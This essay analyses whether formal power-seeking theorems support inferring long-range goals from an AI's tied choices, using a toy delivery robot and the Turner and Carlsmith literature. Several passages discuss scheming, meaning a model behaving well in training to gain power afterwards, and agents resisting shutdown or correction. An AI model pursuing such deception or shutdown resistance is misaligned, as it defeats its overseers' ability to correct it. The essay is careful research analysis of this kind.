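# What power-seeking theorems say about choices that the training reward leaves tied

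## What are reward slack, ties and goals that outlast an episode?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behavior and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Often several actions earn exactly the same reward, and the system still has to choose one. Its choice can seem like a clue to what it wants. Suppose it chooses the action that keeps more options open. One might argue that options are only worth having for a system that means to use them, so this system probably cares about something that comes after the period in which training scored it.

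The inference matters because a model with plans for later might deceive its trainers, behaving well during training in order to gain power afterwards. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this scheming. His gut estimate is a probability of about 25% for a somewhat-better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, knows that it is in training and is trained with the standard methods of the time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options open, which seems to give the inference some mathematical support. But the observer in the story is looking at one choice under one reward function, which ranks the actions equally, so working out what that choice could reveal takes some care.

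### A parcel and a fork

A delivery robot in a small building can serve as an example. Each situation it can be in is a state, and in each state it has some actions available. The robot has delivered a parcel, collected a reward of 1 and reached a fork. Going left takes it into a corridor that leads to only one final place, L. Going right takes it into a hall that leads to three final places, R1, R2 and R3. Every final place is two steps from the fork, and the robot stays in whichever one it reaches. The training reward is zero in the corridor, the hall and all four final places.

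A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state. An agent that goes left at the fork is following a different policy from one that goes right and then on to R2. An optimal policy earns the highest expected reward possible in the environment. Future reward usually counts for less than present reward because it is multiplied by a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value at a discount rate of 0.5, and about nine tenths at 0.99.

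The equal distances matter because of this discounting. If all four final places gave a reward of 5 instead of zero, the robot would still gain nothing by choosing one over another, since the delay would shrink the 5 by the same factor on both sides. If the hall were one step longer, going left would be worth slightly more.

The two sides do differ in how many endings remain reachable, with one after a left turn and three after a right turn. Option preservation means choosing the action that keeps more distinct outcomes reachable, which at this fork is turning right. Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a similar fork, whose right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side and more.

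### Ties and reward slack

A tie is a choice with two or more optimal actions, such as left and right at the fork. Following Turner and colleagues' definition, an action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there.

Near-ties need a little notation. Write Q(s, a) for the most reward, discounted and on average, that an agent can still earn if it takes action a in state s and does as well as possible from then on. Write V(s) for the largest of these numbers in state s. The reward slack at s, for a margin e, consists of the actions that fall short of the best by no more than e:

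Slack(s, e) = { a : Q(s, a) ≥ V(s) − e }

When e = 0, only optimal actions qualify, and there is a tie if at least two actions are optimal. If turning right reduced the robot's reward by 0.01, the fork would no longer be a tie, but turning right would still be within the slack for e = 0.01.

Small losses at single choices can add up, so whether behavior "within the slack" loses little reward overall depends on how often it occurs. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), a paper on policies that recommend a set of near-optimal actions instead of a single one, proves a bound on the total. An agent that gives up at most e at every state loses at most e/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount rate. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 1, the value of a whole parcel. For e = 0 the bound is zero, so an agent can pick freely among tied actions at every state without losing any reward.

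Designers of planning algorithms deliberately build in this kind of slack. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein let a planner accept slightly less than the best value on one objective to do better on a lower-priority one. Their example is a partly self-driving car that keeps travel time short and, within the slack, drives itself for as much of the trip as it can. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes an algorithm that collects the actions within a "small slack parameter" of the best and uses the next objective to choose among them. In both cases the designer writes down the lower-priority objective. Nobody has written one down for the parcel robot, so an observer who infers a long-range goal from a right turn is in effect guessing at an unwritten objective.

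In the literature on scheming, "slack" is also used for how much room a training process leaves for models that earn less reward than they could (Carlsmith 2023, *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*). Carlsmith compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and a high-slack process to a firm that keeps staff as long as they sometimes bring in some money. He writes, "I don't have a great way of making it much more precise", and thinks the notion may turn out to be misleading. He guesses that pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text, leaves less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows, and that developers could probably reduce slack by training longer on more data.

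Reward slack is a property of a single choice, whereas Carlsmith's slack is a property of a whole training process. Reducing Carlsmith's slack as far as possible would still leave the fork tied, because neither direction earns less reward. A similar tie arises in one of Carlsmith's examples, where training rewards a model for getting gold coins and the only gold things it encounters are coins. A model whose goal is to get gold things in general scores exactly as well as one whose goal is to get coins, so even the strictest training could produce either. Distinguishing the two models requires a new situation, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a coin.

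The two notions overlap when choices are nearly tied. If turning right reduces the reward by 0.01, a training process with little slack in Carlsmith's sense would gradually remove the habit of turning right, while one with more slack might never remove it.

### Where the episode ends

All of this assumes we know when the scoring stops, which is harder to determine than it looks. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers have picked, usually with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or a parcel run. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training directly pressures the model to earn reward. Its length depends on which consequences of an action can causally affect the updates to the model. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, no update could respond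 to anything that happened after July 1, so the incentivized episode lasted at most six months and may have been far shorter. Carlsmith uses "episode" alone to mean the incentivized kind, and the inference from tied choices requires that meaning too.

Developers can easily get an episode's length wrong. For example, an agent might choose each day between keeping 1 point and giving the next day's agent 10, with each day counted as an episode. According to Carlsmith, simple policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them, teaches the agent to keep the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, can teach it to give instead. In a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues, whose plots Carlsmith reprints, three agents learned to keep the point and two learned to give almost 90% of the time, although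 the algorithm ignored reward from later days. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent which usually gives will mostly act on days when it has just received points, so its estimate of the reward from giving includes those points.

The answer to the same question determines whether the parcel robot's options are tied. Suppose the next parcel is quicker to collect from R2, and the algorithm lets that saving affect the updates for the earlier turn. Then turning right earns more reward in training, and the robot learns to do it in the ordinary way. The turn is therefore no evidence of a goal that extends past the incentivized episode, whatever the developers meant to count as an episode.

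A beyond-episode goal is a goal that concerns what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith's illustration is a model that training rewards for the gold coins it gets within ten minutes. It could end up wanting coins in those ten minutes, or coins over all time. If it never gets the chance to trade coins now for coins later, both goals may earn the same reward. The updates respond only to the ten minutes, but this does not stop them from producing a model that looks further ahead. (Evolution has been running for a few billion years, and some people nonetheless make plans for the next trillion.)

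The definition depends on how far into the future the goal extends, not on whether training favored it. Carlsmith also applies the label to a model whose overseers judge its actions well in the short term and so reward it for really pursuing a company's long-term profit.

Scheming requires a beyond-episode goal almost by definition. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense understands that it is in training, has a goal that extends past the episode, and seeks reward because it expects this to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. That later power would be useless to a model that cares about nothing after the episode. The goal alone does not make a model a schemer, since the model may not know that it is in training, or may judge that seeking reward would not advance its goal. Still, an observer who could infer such goals from tied choices would have a test for one of the requirements of scheming.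 The test would be attractive because a schemer has every reason to give the rewarded answer wherever there is one, and at a tie no answer earns more reward than the others.

### What training does with a choice that costs nothing

Training won't necessarily remove a stray goal of this kind. Carlsmith argues that it punishes beyond-episode goals to the extent that they lead the model to sacrifice reward on the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a math problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter calling on the world to solve it sometime in the next century. The model scores badly, and the updates push against whatever produced the letter. A right turn at the fork sacrifices no reward, so the updates don't push against the goal behind it.

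Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models on tasks with checkable answers, samples a group of attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the robot makes four runs, two to the left and two to the right, and delivers the parcel every time, each run earns 1, the average is 1, and every difference is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that whenever all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the reward-driven part of the gradient is exactly zero, leaving only a separate penalty for straying from a reference model, if the developers use one.

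The same holds for the objective that such algorithms maximize. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that once a policy puts all its probability on outputs that earn full reward, it is at a maximum, however it spreads the probability among them. A robot that always turns left, one that always turns right and one that tosses a coin all score the same, and the gradient doesn't move any of them toward another.

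The zero depends on every run succeeding. Suppose the robot drops the parcel on one of its two left-hand runs. The average falls to 0.75, so each successful run gets a credit of 0.25 (before scaling) and the failed run gets −0.75. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when reward comes only at the end, every step of an attempt receives the same credit, including filler. The right turn therefore gets 0.25 twice, while the left turn gets 0.25 once and −0.75 once. The update favors turning right because of the dropped parcel, even though the drop had nothing to do with direction.

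Over very many runs these accidents average out for the robot, since its grip on the parcel does not depend on which way it later turns. Any actual training run is finite, so they may not average out fully. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) reaches a similar result in a noise-free model of GRPO, where equally correct outputs keep their initial relative odds. Those odds can drift when the batches are small.

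Where developers do add the penalty for straying, there is a formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing the formula for a right turn by the formula for a left turn gives

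new odds of right = old odds of right × exp((R_right − R_left)/β)

At an exact tie the exponential equals 1 whatever the value of β, so the odds at the fork stay what they were before reinforcement learning began. With the toll of 0.01, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of turning right by about 0.9, which hardly matters, while a β of 0.001 multiplies them by about 0.00005, which nearly eliminates the habit. In this idealized setting, where training reaches the maximum, β is one precise way to represent Carlsmith's slack.

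Something other than a difference in training reward must therefore determine which way the robot turns at the fork, and that is the tie-breaking rule. It could be a goal, a habit from before training, or a chance effect of a few training batches. An observer who sees the robot turn right and concludes that it has plans for after the episode has chosen just one of these explanations. Training could have left such a goal intact because turning right loses no reward, but it could have left a habit that serves no goal intact for the same reason.

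## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues fix the environment, let the reward function vary, and count the reward functions for which each action is optimal. Their theorems give conditions under which the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. The observer at the fork has a different question, which is why one robot with one reward function turned right. What the observer can conclude from the theorems depends on the technical meanings of "options" and "most".

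### Options as visit distributions

The theorems start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions, with the reward function removed. What remains is a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An agent that follows some policy from a given state will spend a certain amount of time in each of the others. Its visit distribution records these amounts, discounted in the same way as reward:

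time in x = sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × (probability that the agent is in x after t steps)

If the robot goes left, it spends one step at the fork, one step in the corridor and every later step in L. Its visit distribution is 1 at the fork, γ in the corridor and γ²/(1 − γ) in L. At a discount rate of 0.9, these values are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. If the robot goes right and then to R2, the fork, the hall and R2 have the same three values.

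The reward a policy earns is the sum, over all states, of the time it spends in each state multiplied by the reward there. The environment alone determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function supplies the weights. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the set of visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. The robot has four options at the fork, one beginning with a left turn and three beginning with a right turn.

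The results don't need to cover options that could never be the single best choice, which Turner and colleagues call dominated. In their version of the fork, the agent can stay in either of two states on the right or alternate between them. Alternating is dominated because it earns a weighted average of the two rewards, which is never more than the agent would earn by staying in the better state.

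### How a swap of rewards settles the count

The right-hand branch of the robot's building contains a copy of the left-hand branch. If we swap the labels "corridor" and "hall", and "L" and "R1", the visit distribution for going left becomes the one for going right to R1. In general, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some states in pairs turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The timing has to match exactly. If the hall were one step longer, the robot would reach R1 a step later than it reaches L, and no swap of labels would turn one visit distribution into the other.

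Next, Turner and colleagues group reward functions into families called orbits. A reward function's orbit contains every reward function you can get by reassigning its values among the states. If the fork, the corridor, the hall and the four final places all have different rewards, there are 7! = 5,040 ways to reassign them. Turner and colleagues say that right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, only right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as only left is.

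This definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" in that it is satisfied even when equal numbers of members favor right and left. Members for which both turns are optimal, like the robot's own training reward, count for neither side. The definition is also stronger in that the condition has to hold in every orbit, whichever reward function one starts from. It also covers uncertainty about the reward. One can permute a probability distribution over reward functions in the same way and count the permuted distributions under which right is more likely than left to be optimal. A single known reward function is the special case in which the distribution assigns that function probability 1.

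The proof that going right is best at least as often as going left relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose L has a reward of 4, R1 has 3, R2 has 2, R3 has 1 and the other states have 0, so that going left is best. If we swap the rewards of L and R1, and those of the corridor and the hall, R1 has the reward of 4 and going right is best.

The same exchange works for any reward function R that makes left strictly better. Write left(R) for the most the robot can earn under R if it starts by going left, right(R) for the most it can earn if it starts by going right, and R* for the reward function after the exchange. Whatever the robot could earn on the left under R, it can earn in the copy under R*, so right(R*) is at least left(R). Exchanging twice restores R, so by the same argument right(R) is at least left(R*). If left(R) is greater than right(R), these facts line up as follows:

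right(R*) ≥ left(R) > right(R) ≥ left(R*)

So right is strictly better under R*. The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that makes left best is matched with its own reward function that makes right best. The reverse is not true. If R2 has the 4, going right is best both before and after the exchange, so that reward function is not matched with one that makes left best.

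If the rewards of the fork, the corridor and the hall stay at zero, the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the robot's four final places in 24 ways. All four places are equally far away, so the best turn is the one that leads to the 4. The 4 is at L in 6 of the 24 arrangements, since the other three values have six possible orders, and somewhere on the right in the other 18. Turning right is therefore best for three quarters of these reward functions. Exchanging L and R1 matches the 6 arrangements with the 4 at L to the 6 with the 4 at R1, which leaves a surplus of 12 arrangements that favor turning right.

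### The three results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 generalizes this argument. It compares two actions at one state and requires that the options following one action contain a copy of the options following the other. It also requires that the agent can enter either branch from that state only by taking the corresponding action, or another action with exactly the same effect. Without this second condition, exchanging the rewards of the two branches could change the value of another action at that state. A third door at the fork that also led to R1 would violate this condition.

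When both conditions hold, the action with the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions, in the voting sense, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. A draw is still possible, and one occurs at a discount rate of 0 if the rewards of the corridor and the hall also vary, because the robot then compares only those two rewards. To rule out a draw in every orbit, the larger branch must contain an option outside the copy that is the single best choice for some reward function. R2 and R3 are such options, so the reverse claim, that left is optimal for most reward functions, is false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

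Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately leaves strictly fewer options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid it. But they describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy. In the longer hall, for example, one extra step destroys the copy, even though the right still has three places and the left has one.

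Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem by considering only agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit of discounting as the discount rate approaches 1. For such an agent, only the long-run division of its time among the states matters, not what happens on the way there. The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, and the two sets together share no states with any remaining pattern that could be the single best choice, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up in the larger set.

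Once timing no longer matters, the theorem applies much more widely. If the hall were a hundred steps longer, the robot would still have the same four long-run patterns, "always in L" and its three counterparts on the right. Turner and colleagues also mention an agent that can move freely among three similar rooms. Its long-run patterns divide into three matching sets, one for each room, which provide the copies the theorem requires. However, the theorem covers only average reward. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect this case with discount rates that are merely close to 1.

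Corollary 6.14 follows from the theorem and also holds only for average reward. It concerns states in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for any one of them, it is average-optimal under most reward functions to end up somewhere else. If the agent can reach at least three, the reverse claim is false.

The warnings about AI systems resisting shutdown draw on this corollary. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but replace its score with arbitrary reward functions. A player who walks into a ghost enters a "game over" state and can never leave it, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Not dying immediately is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing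 like Pac-Man's score. Turner and colleagues also model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave.

The corollary constrains where an agent ends up, but not the route it takes. Few reward functions make it best for a robot to idle forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, but many may lead it across that spot. This distinction doesn't matter for shutdown, because an agent that enters the shutdown state stays there.

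### POWER and how it differs from being optimal

Nothing so far has required a definition of power. Turner and colleagues define it separately, as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write it in capitals to mark the technical sense. Take a probability distribution over reward functions, let V_R(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent can earn from state s under reward function R, and let E stand for the average over the distribution. Then

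POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount rate approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the corridor the robot can only go to L, so the POWER of the corridor is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the hall it can choose the best of three places, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so the right turn seeks more POWER here.

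These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If all the weight were on a reward function that gives reward only at L, the corridor would have more POWER than the hall. The first part of Proposition 6.9 gives a general result for cases where the copy condition holds and the agent can't return to the fork after taking the smaller branch. In those cases, the action with the larger set of options seeks at least as much POWER under most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate. "Most" is again defined by orbits, this time orbits of distributions.

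Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount rate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses very little POWER by making a move it can immediately undo, and large differences arise only where a move is slow or impossible to undo.

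A small counterexample in the paper's appendix shows that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. An agent chooses between two actions, with rewards again independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the discount rate taken to its limit of 1. The first action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. The agent can reach every long-run outcome worth having after the first action that it can reach after the second, but for most reward functions the first action is a detour.

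The two measures can diverge because POWER is a mean, while the vote behaves more like a median. An action that is much better for a third of the reward functions and slightly worse for the rest has the higher average but loses the vote. For agents that maximize average reward, the larger branch does better on both measures at forks where the branches lead to entirely separate long-run outcomes and one branch contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

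POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward function. Turner and colleagues remark that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that someone therefore has the power to win. They sketch a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows of, and describe an environment in which one action seeks more POWER and the other seeks more of the variant.

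### Retargetability in place of optimality

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) look for a weaker property, retargetability, that gives the same kind of majority. They consider any rule that takes a goal parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set of outcomes B if there is one fixed permutation that, applied to any parameter that makes A more likely than B, gives a parameter that makes B more likely than A.

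An agent that chooses optimally at the fork satisfies this condition, because swapping the rewards of L and R1 turns every reward function that makes it go left into one that makes it go right. But the counting argument requires only this reversal and doesn't assume that the agent is optimal.

The 2021 paper left open whether a much larger set of options guarantees a much larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli prove this stronger result by using several permutations. Suppose n permutations each reverse the preference, the rule accepts all the permuted parameters, and no two permutations ever produce the same parameter. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favoring B as favoring A.

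The robot has three such permutations, exchanging L with R1, with R2 and with R3. Each turns the six arrangements with the 4 at L into six arrangements with the 4 on the right, and no arrangement appears twice because the 4 lands in a different place each time. Six times three is 18, so this accounts for every vote on the right and gives the majority of 3 to 1. (The rewards of the corridor and the hall stay at zero here. Since all three places on the right share one hall, the simple count would not carry over to every discount rate if those rewards varied.)

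Turner and Tadepalli show that many decision rules are retargetable. The table applies some of them to the robot's 24 arrangements. The robot uses each rule to pick a final place and then goes there. The columns count the arrangements in which it is more likely to end up on one side than on the other. A Boltzmann-rational robot picks each place with a probability proportional to exp(value/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. A satisficing robot picks at random among the places worth at least some threshold.

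| Rule for picking a final place | Left more likely | Right more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Lowest value | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 1 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Any place at random | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Always L | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The Boltzmann-rational robot goes left about 64% of the time when the 4 is at L and about 24% of the time when the 3 is there, so it favors left in the same six arrangements as the optimal robot. The robot that seeks the lowest value earns as little reward as possible, but it also turns right for three quarters of the reward functions, because the 1 is on the right in 18 arrangements. This majority comes from the number of places on each side and has little to do with skill at earning reward.

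For the satisficing robot, the two acceptable places are those with the 3 and the 4. If both are on the right, it always goes right. If one of them is L, it is equally likely to go either way. Turner and Tadepalli get a similar pattern in a small Pac-Man example with one fatal outcome and two that require survival. Their satisficing agent favors survival under two of the six permutations and is evenly split under the other four. The caption to their tables gives a two-thirds majority for this rule as well, which doesn't match the entries. The theorem still holds because it concerns only strict preferences.

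The robot that always goes to L is not retargetable. It ignores the reward function, so rearranging the rewards cannot change what it does, and the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli call this kind of rule stubborn.

The random robot favors the right because it picks at random from the four final places. If it tossed a coin to choose between the two turns instead, both sides would be equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. So we need to know what a rule is choosing among before we can say which set is larger.

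They make the same point with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player begins with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four lead to death. A rule that is retargetable across the immediate actions will tend to pick one of those four. A rule that is retargetable across what happens later in the game will tend to pick the ladder, since almost all the later outcomes can be reached only by climbing down it.

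Turner and Tadepalli also extend the idea from single decisions to training. The parameter is now the reward function that developers choose, and the outcome is what the trained policy does. DQN, an early algorithm that combined Q-learning with neural networks, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. So rewards in other rooms cannot influence the policy, and rearranging them will not get the player out.

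Now suppose that a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the player earns a fixed reward for each type of item it is carrying at the end. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If the key is worth more, the trained policy may stay where it is, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm is one that developers can direct toward many different tasks. They support this conjecture with examples, but the theorem does not prove it.

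### What the majority is a majority of

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, lead author Turner (2022) reports that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and that similar incentives arise under a wide range of decision-making procedures. He draws a strong conclusion from this work, arguing that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with ours.

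Getting from "most reward functions" to "very probably" requires a premise that the theorems do not establish, roughly that an agent is as likely to have one goal in an orbit as any other. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that saying a result holds for "most" members of an orbit weights them all equally, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

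Even with that premise, we can't infer whether any particular agent values having options. The robot whose reward function puts the 4 at R2 turns right because R2 is on the right. If we bricked up R1 and R3, the hall would offer no more options than the corridor, and the robot would still turn right. Likewise, each of the 18 reward functions in the majority makes one place on the right the best destination, and the other two places there don't affect the choice. Most of the reward functions make turning right the best choice because more of the possible destinations are there.

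An observer who knew that the robot was pursuing one of the 24 reward functions could therefore infer from a right turn that the 4 is not at L. But the observer could not conclude that the robot wanted to keep three places available, because none of the 24 reward functions rewards that.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Their model assumes a finite environment whose current state the agent can fully observe, but in most real-world tasks the agent can observe only part of the state. They study optimal policies, and even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. They do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents, and they say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

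The 2022 theorem drops the assumption of optimality but has other limits. Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They also warn that they use "reward function" loosely when they discuss a trained agent's goals, because training on a reward does not ensure that the resulting policy pursues that reward in new situations. Some of the power-seeking that the theorem covers may also be harmless. In their example, we would want a robotic cartographer to avoid being deactivated.

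Another caveat is that designers do not choose reward functions at random and usually try to specify good ones. This matters because Turner and colleagues write that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make power-seeking optimal, wherever their conditions hold, if there is no other information. They respond that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The parcel robot's own reward function gives no incentive either way.

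## What do the theorems say when optimal actions are tied?

The theorems cover the parcel robot's training reward, as they cover every reward function one could write for the building. But for this reward, they imply only that turning right is optimal if turning left is. This is true, since both turns are optimal, but it doesn't help predict which way the robot will turn. Predicting a right turn requires a further assumption about how the robot chooses among tied actions.

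### How the definitions treat a tie

Turner and colleagues define an action's "optimality probability" as the probability, over the reward functions we think the agent might have, that at least one optimal policy takes the action. If we know the reward function, this probability is either 1 or 0. For the robot's training reward, it is 1 for both turns. The two numbers add up to 2, so they can't be the chances that the robot will turn left or right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also allows ties in its restatement of the theorem, where the set of optimal acts at a state may have several members.

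The vote within an orbit counts a reward function for one side only if that side's probability is strictly greater. At a tie, both probabilities are 1, so the reward function counts for neither side.

To see the effect on the result, we can move values among the four final places while keeping every other reward at zero. An orbit contains each reward function only once, even if several reassignments of the values produce it, so two 1s and two 0s give six reward functions instead of the 24 that four different values gave.

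| Values in the four final places | Arrangements | Only right optimal | Only left optimal | Both optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Four equal values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a single 1, the better turn is whichever leads to it. With two 1s, three arrangements put one at L and the other on the right, so the turns tie. Left can never be the only optimal turn once two places share the highest value, because there is only one place on the left. But the share of arrangements in which right is the only optimal turn also falls, from three quarters with a single 1 to a half with two, a quarter with three and none with four.

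The robot's training reward provides four equal values. Reassigning them changes nothing, so the orbit contains only this reward, which produces a tie. The vote is therefore zero to zero, which the theorem allows.

Two lemmas in the appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper show that, if we count ties as well as wins, right does at least as well as left in at least half of every orbit. When an orbit has only one member, right must do at least as well as left under that member. For the training reward, this means that 1 is at least 1. Turner and Tadepalli raise this fraction from one half to n/(n + 1) when there are n suitable permutations, which gives three quarters for the robot.

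Counts that include ties are easy to misread. Right is optimal in every arrangement of two 1s, three 1s or four equal values, but left is also optimal in three of the six arrangements of two 1s, in three of the four arrangements of three 1s, and whenever all the values are equal.

Enlarging the orbit to include the delivery point doesn't help either. The robot collected its reward of 1 there and can't return to it from the fork. The 1 can now be in any of eight states. For discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, right is the only optimal turn if the 1 is in the hall or in one of the three places beyond it, and left is the only optimal turn if the 1 is in the corridor or at L. If the 1 is at the fork or the delivery point, the turns tie. Right is therefore the only optimal turn for four reward functions and left for two, but the robot was trained on neither group, because its actual reward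 function has the 1 at the delivery point.

### How common ties are

Turner and colleagues prove that ties have probability zero if we draw the reward function from a continuous distribution. Two options tie when they earn the same total reward, so the rewards of the states must satisfy an equation. Suppose that only the rewards of L and R1 vary, each between 0 and 1. Every possible pair of rewards is a point in a square, and the pairs that tie form its diagonal. A continuous distribution spreads its probability over area, and the diagonal has no area, so it has probability zero. With more states, the diagonal becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, which still has no volume. A finite environment has finitely many pairs of options to compare, so the total probability of a tie is still zero.

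This proof requires the two options to have different visit distributions. If the robot had two buttons that both opened the left-hand door, pressing either one would be equally good under every reward function. Ties with probability zero are also still possible. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies all of the equations.

Near-ties still have a positive probability. If the rewards of the four final places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest reward on the right is within 0.01 of L's reward in about 2% of draws.

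Designers don't draw reward functions from continuous distributions, and many of the rewards they write take only a few values. Suppose each final place independently gets one of m equally likely grades. Whatever the best grade on the right is, L has the same grade with probability 1/m, so this is the probability that the turns tie. It is 1% for a hundred grades, 10% for ten grades and 50% for pass or fail. With pass or fail, the four places can be graded in sixteen ways. Right is the only optimal turn in seven of them, left is the only optimal turn in one, and the turns tie in eight.

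Language models are often trained with pass-or-fail rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a checker that marks each output correct or incorrect as a standard way to improve a model's reasoning. Lochab and colleagues' result implies that such a reward doesn't favor one correct answer over another, so any task with more than one correct answer has a tie. The continuous case is therefore a poor guide to this kind of training.

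Turner and Tadepalli set ties aside in one of their examples. When they discuss training on Montezuma's Revenge, they assume that each type of item has a different positive reward. They remark that this rules out constant rewards, under which "inductive bias" would produce agents that never leave the first room. Inductive bias is a learning algorithm's own leaning when the training signal doesn't decide between policies. This is only an informal expectation about one game, but here Turner and Tadepalli, who proved a power-seeking theorem, expect a tie to leave the agent with fewer options.

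### An argument that would extend the theorems to ties

Someone might still argue from the theorems that the robot will probably turn right. Turner and colleagues do not make the argument reconstructed below, although Turner and Tadepalli prove a special case of it.

1. The training reward leaves several outcomes tied for best.
2. A second criterion chooses among the tied outcomes.
3. This criterion is as likely to favor any one of the tied outcomes as any other.
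4. Therefore, the agent usually takes the branch that contains more of the tied outcomes.

For the robot, the tied outcomes are L, R1, R2 and R3. If the second criterion is equally likely to favor each of them, the robot turns right with probability 3/4. Under the same assumption, the probability of taking any branch is the fraction of the tied outcomes that it contains.

The mathematics is the same as before, except that the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are now scores on the second criterion instead of rewards. The robot again goes right under 18 of the 24 rankings. The training reward affects the result only by determining which outcomes are compared on the second criterion.

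Turner and Tadepalli prove that the usual majority also holds in the special case of an agent that picks uniformly at random among the optimal outcomes. When the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0 and one of the 1s is at L, two of the three best outcomes are on the right, so the agent turns right with probability 2/3. When all four values are equal, it turns right with probability 3/4. A reward function that counted for neither side now counts for the right, only because we added the rule for choosing at random.

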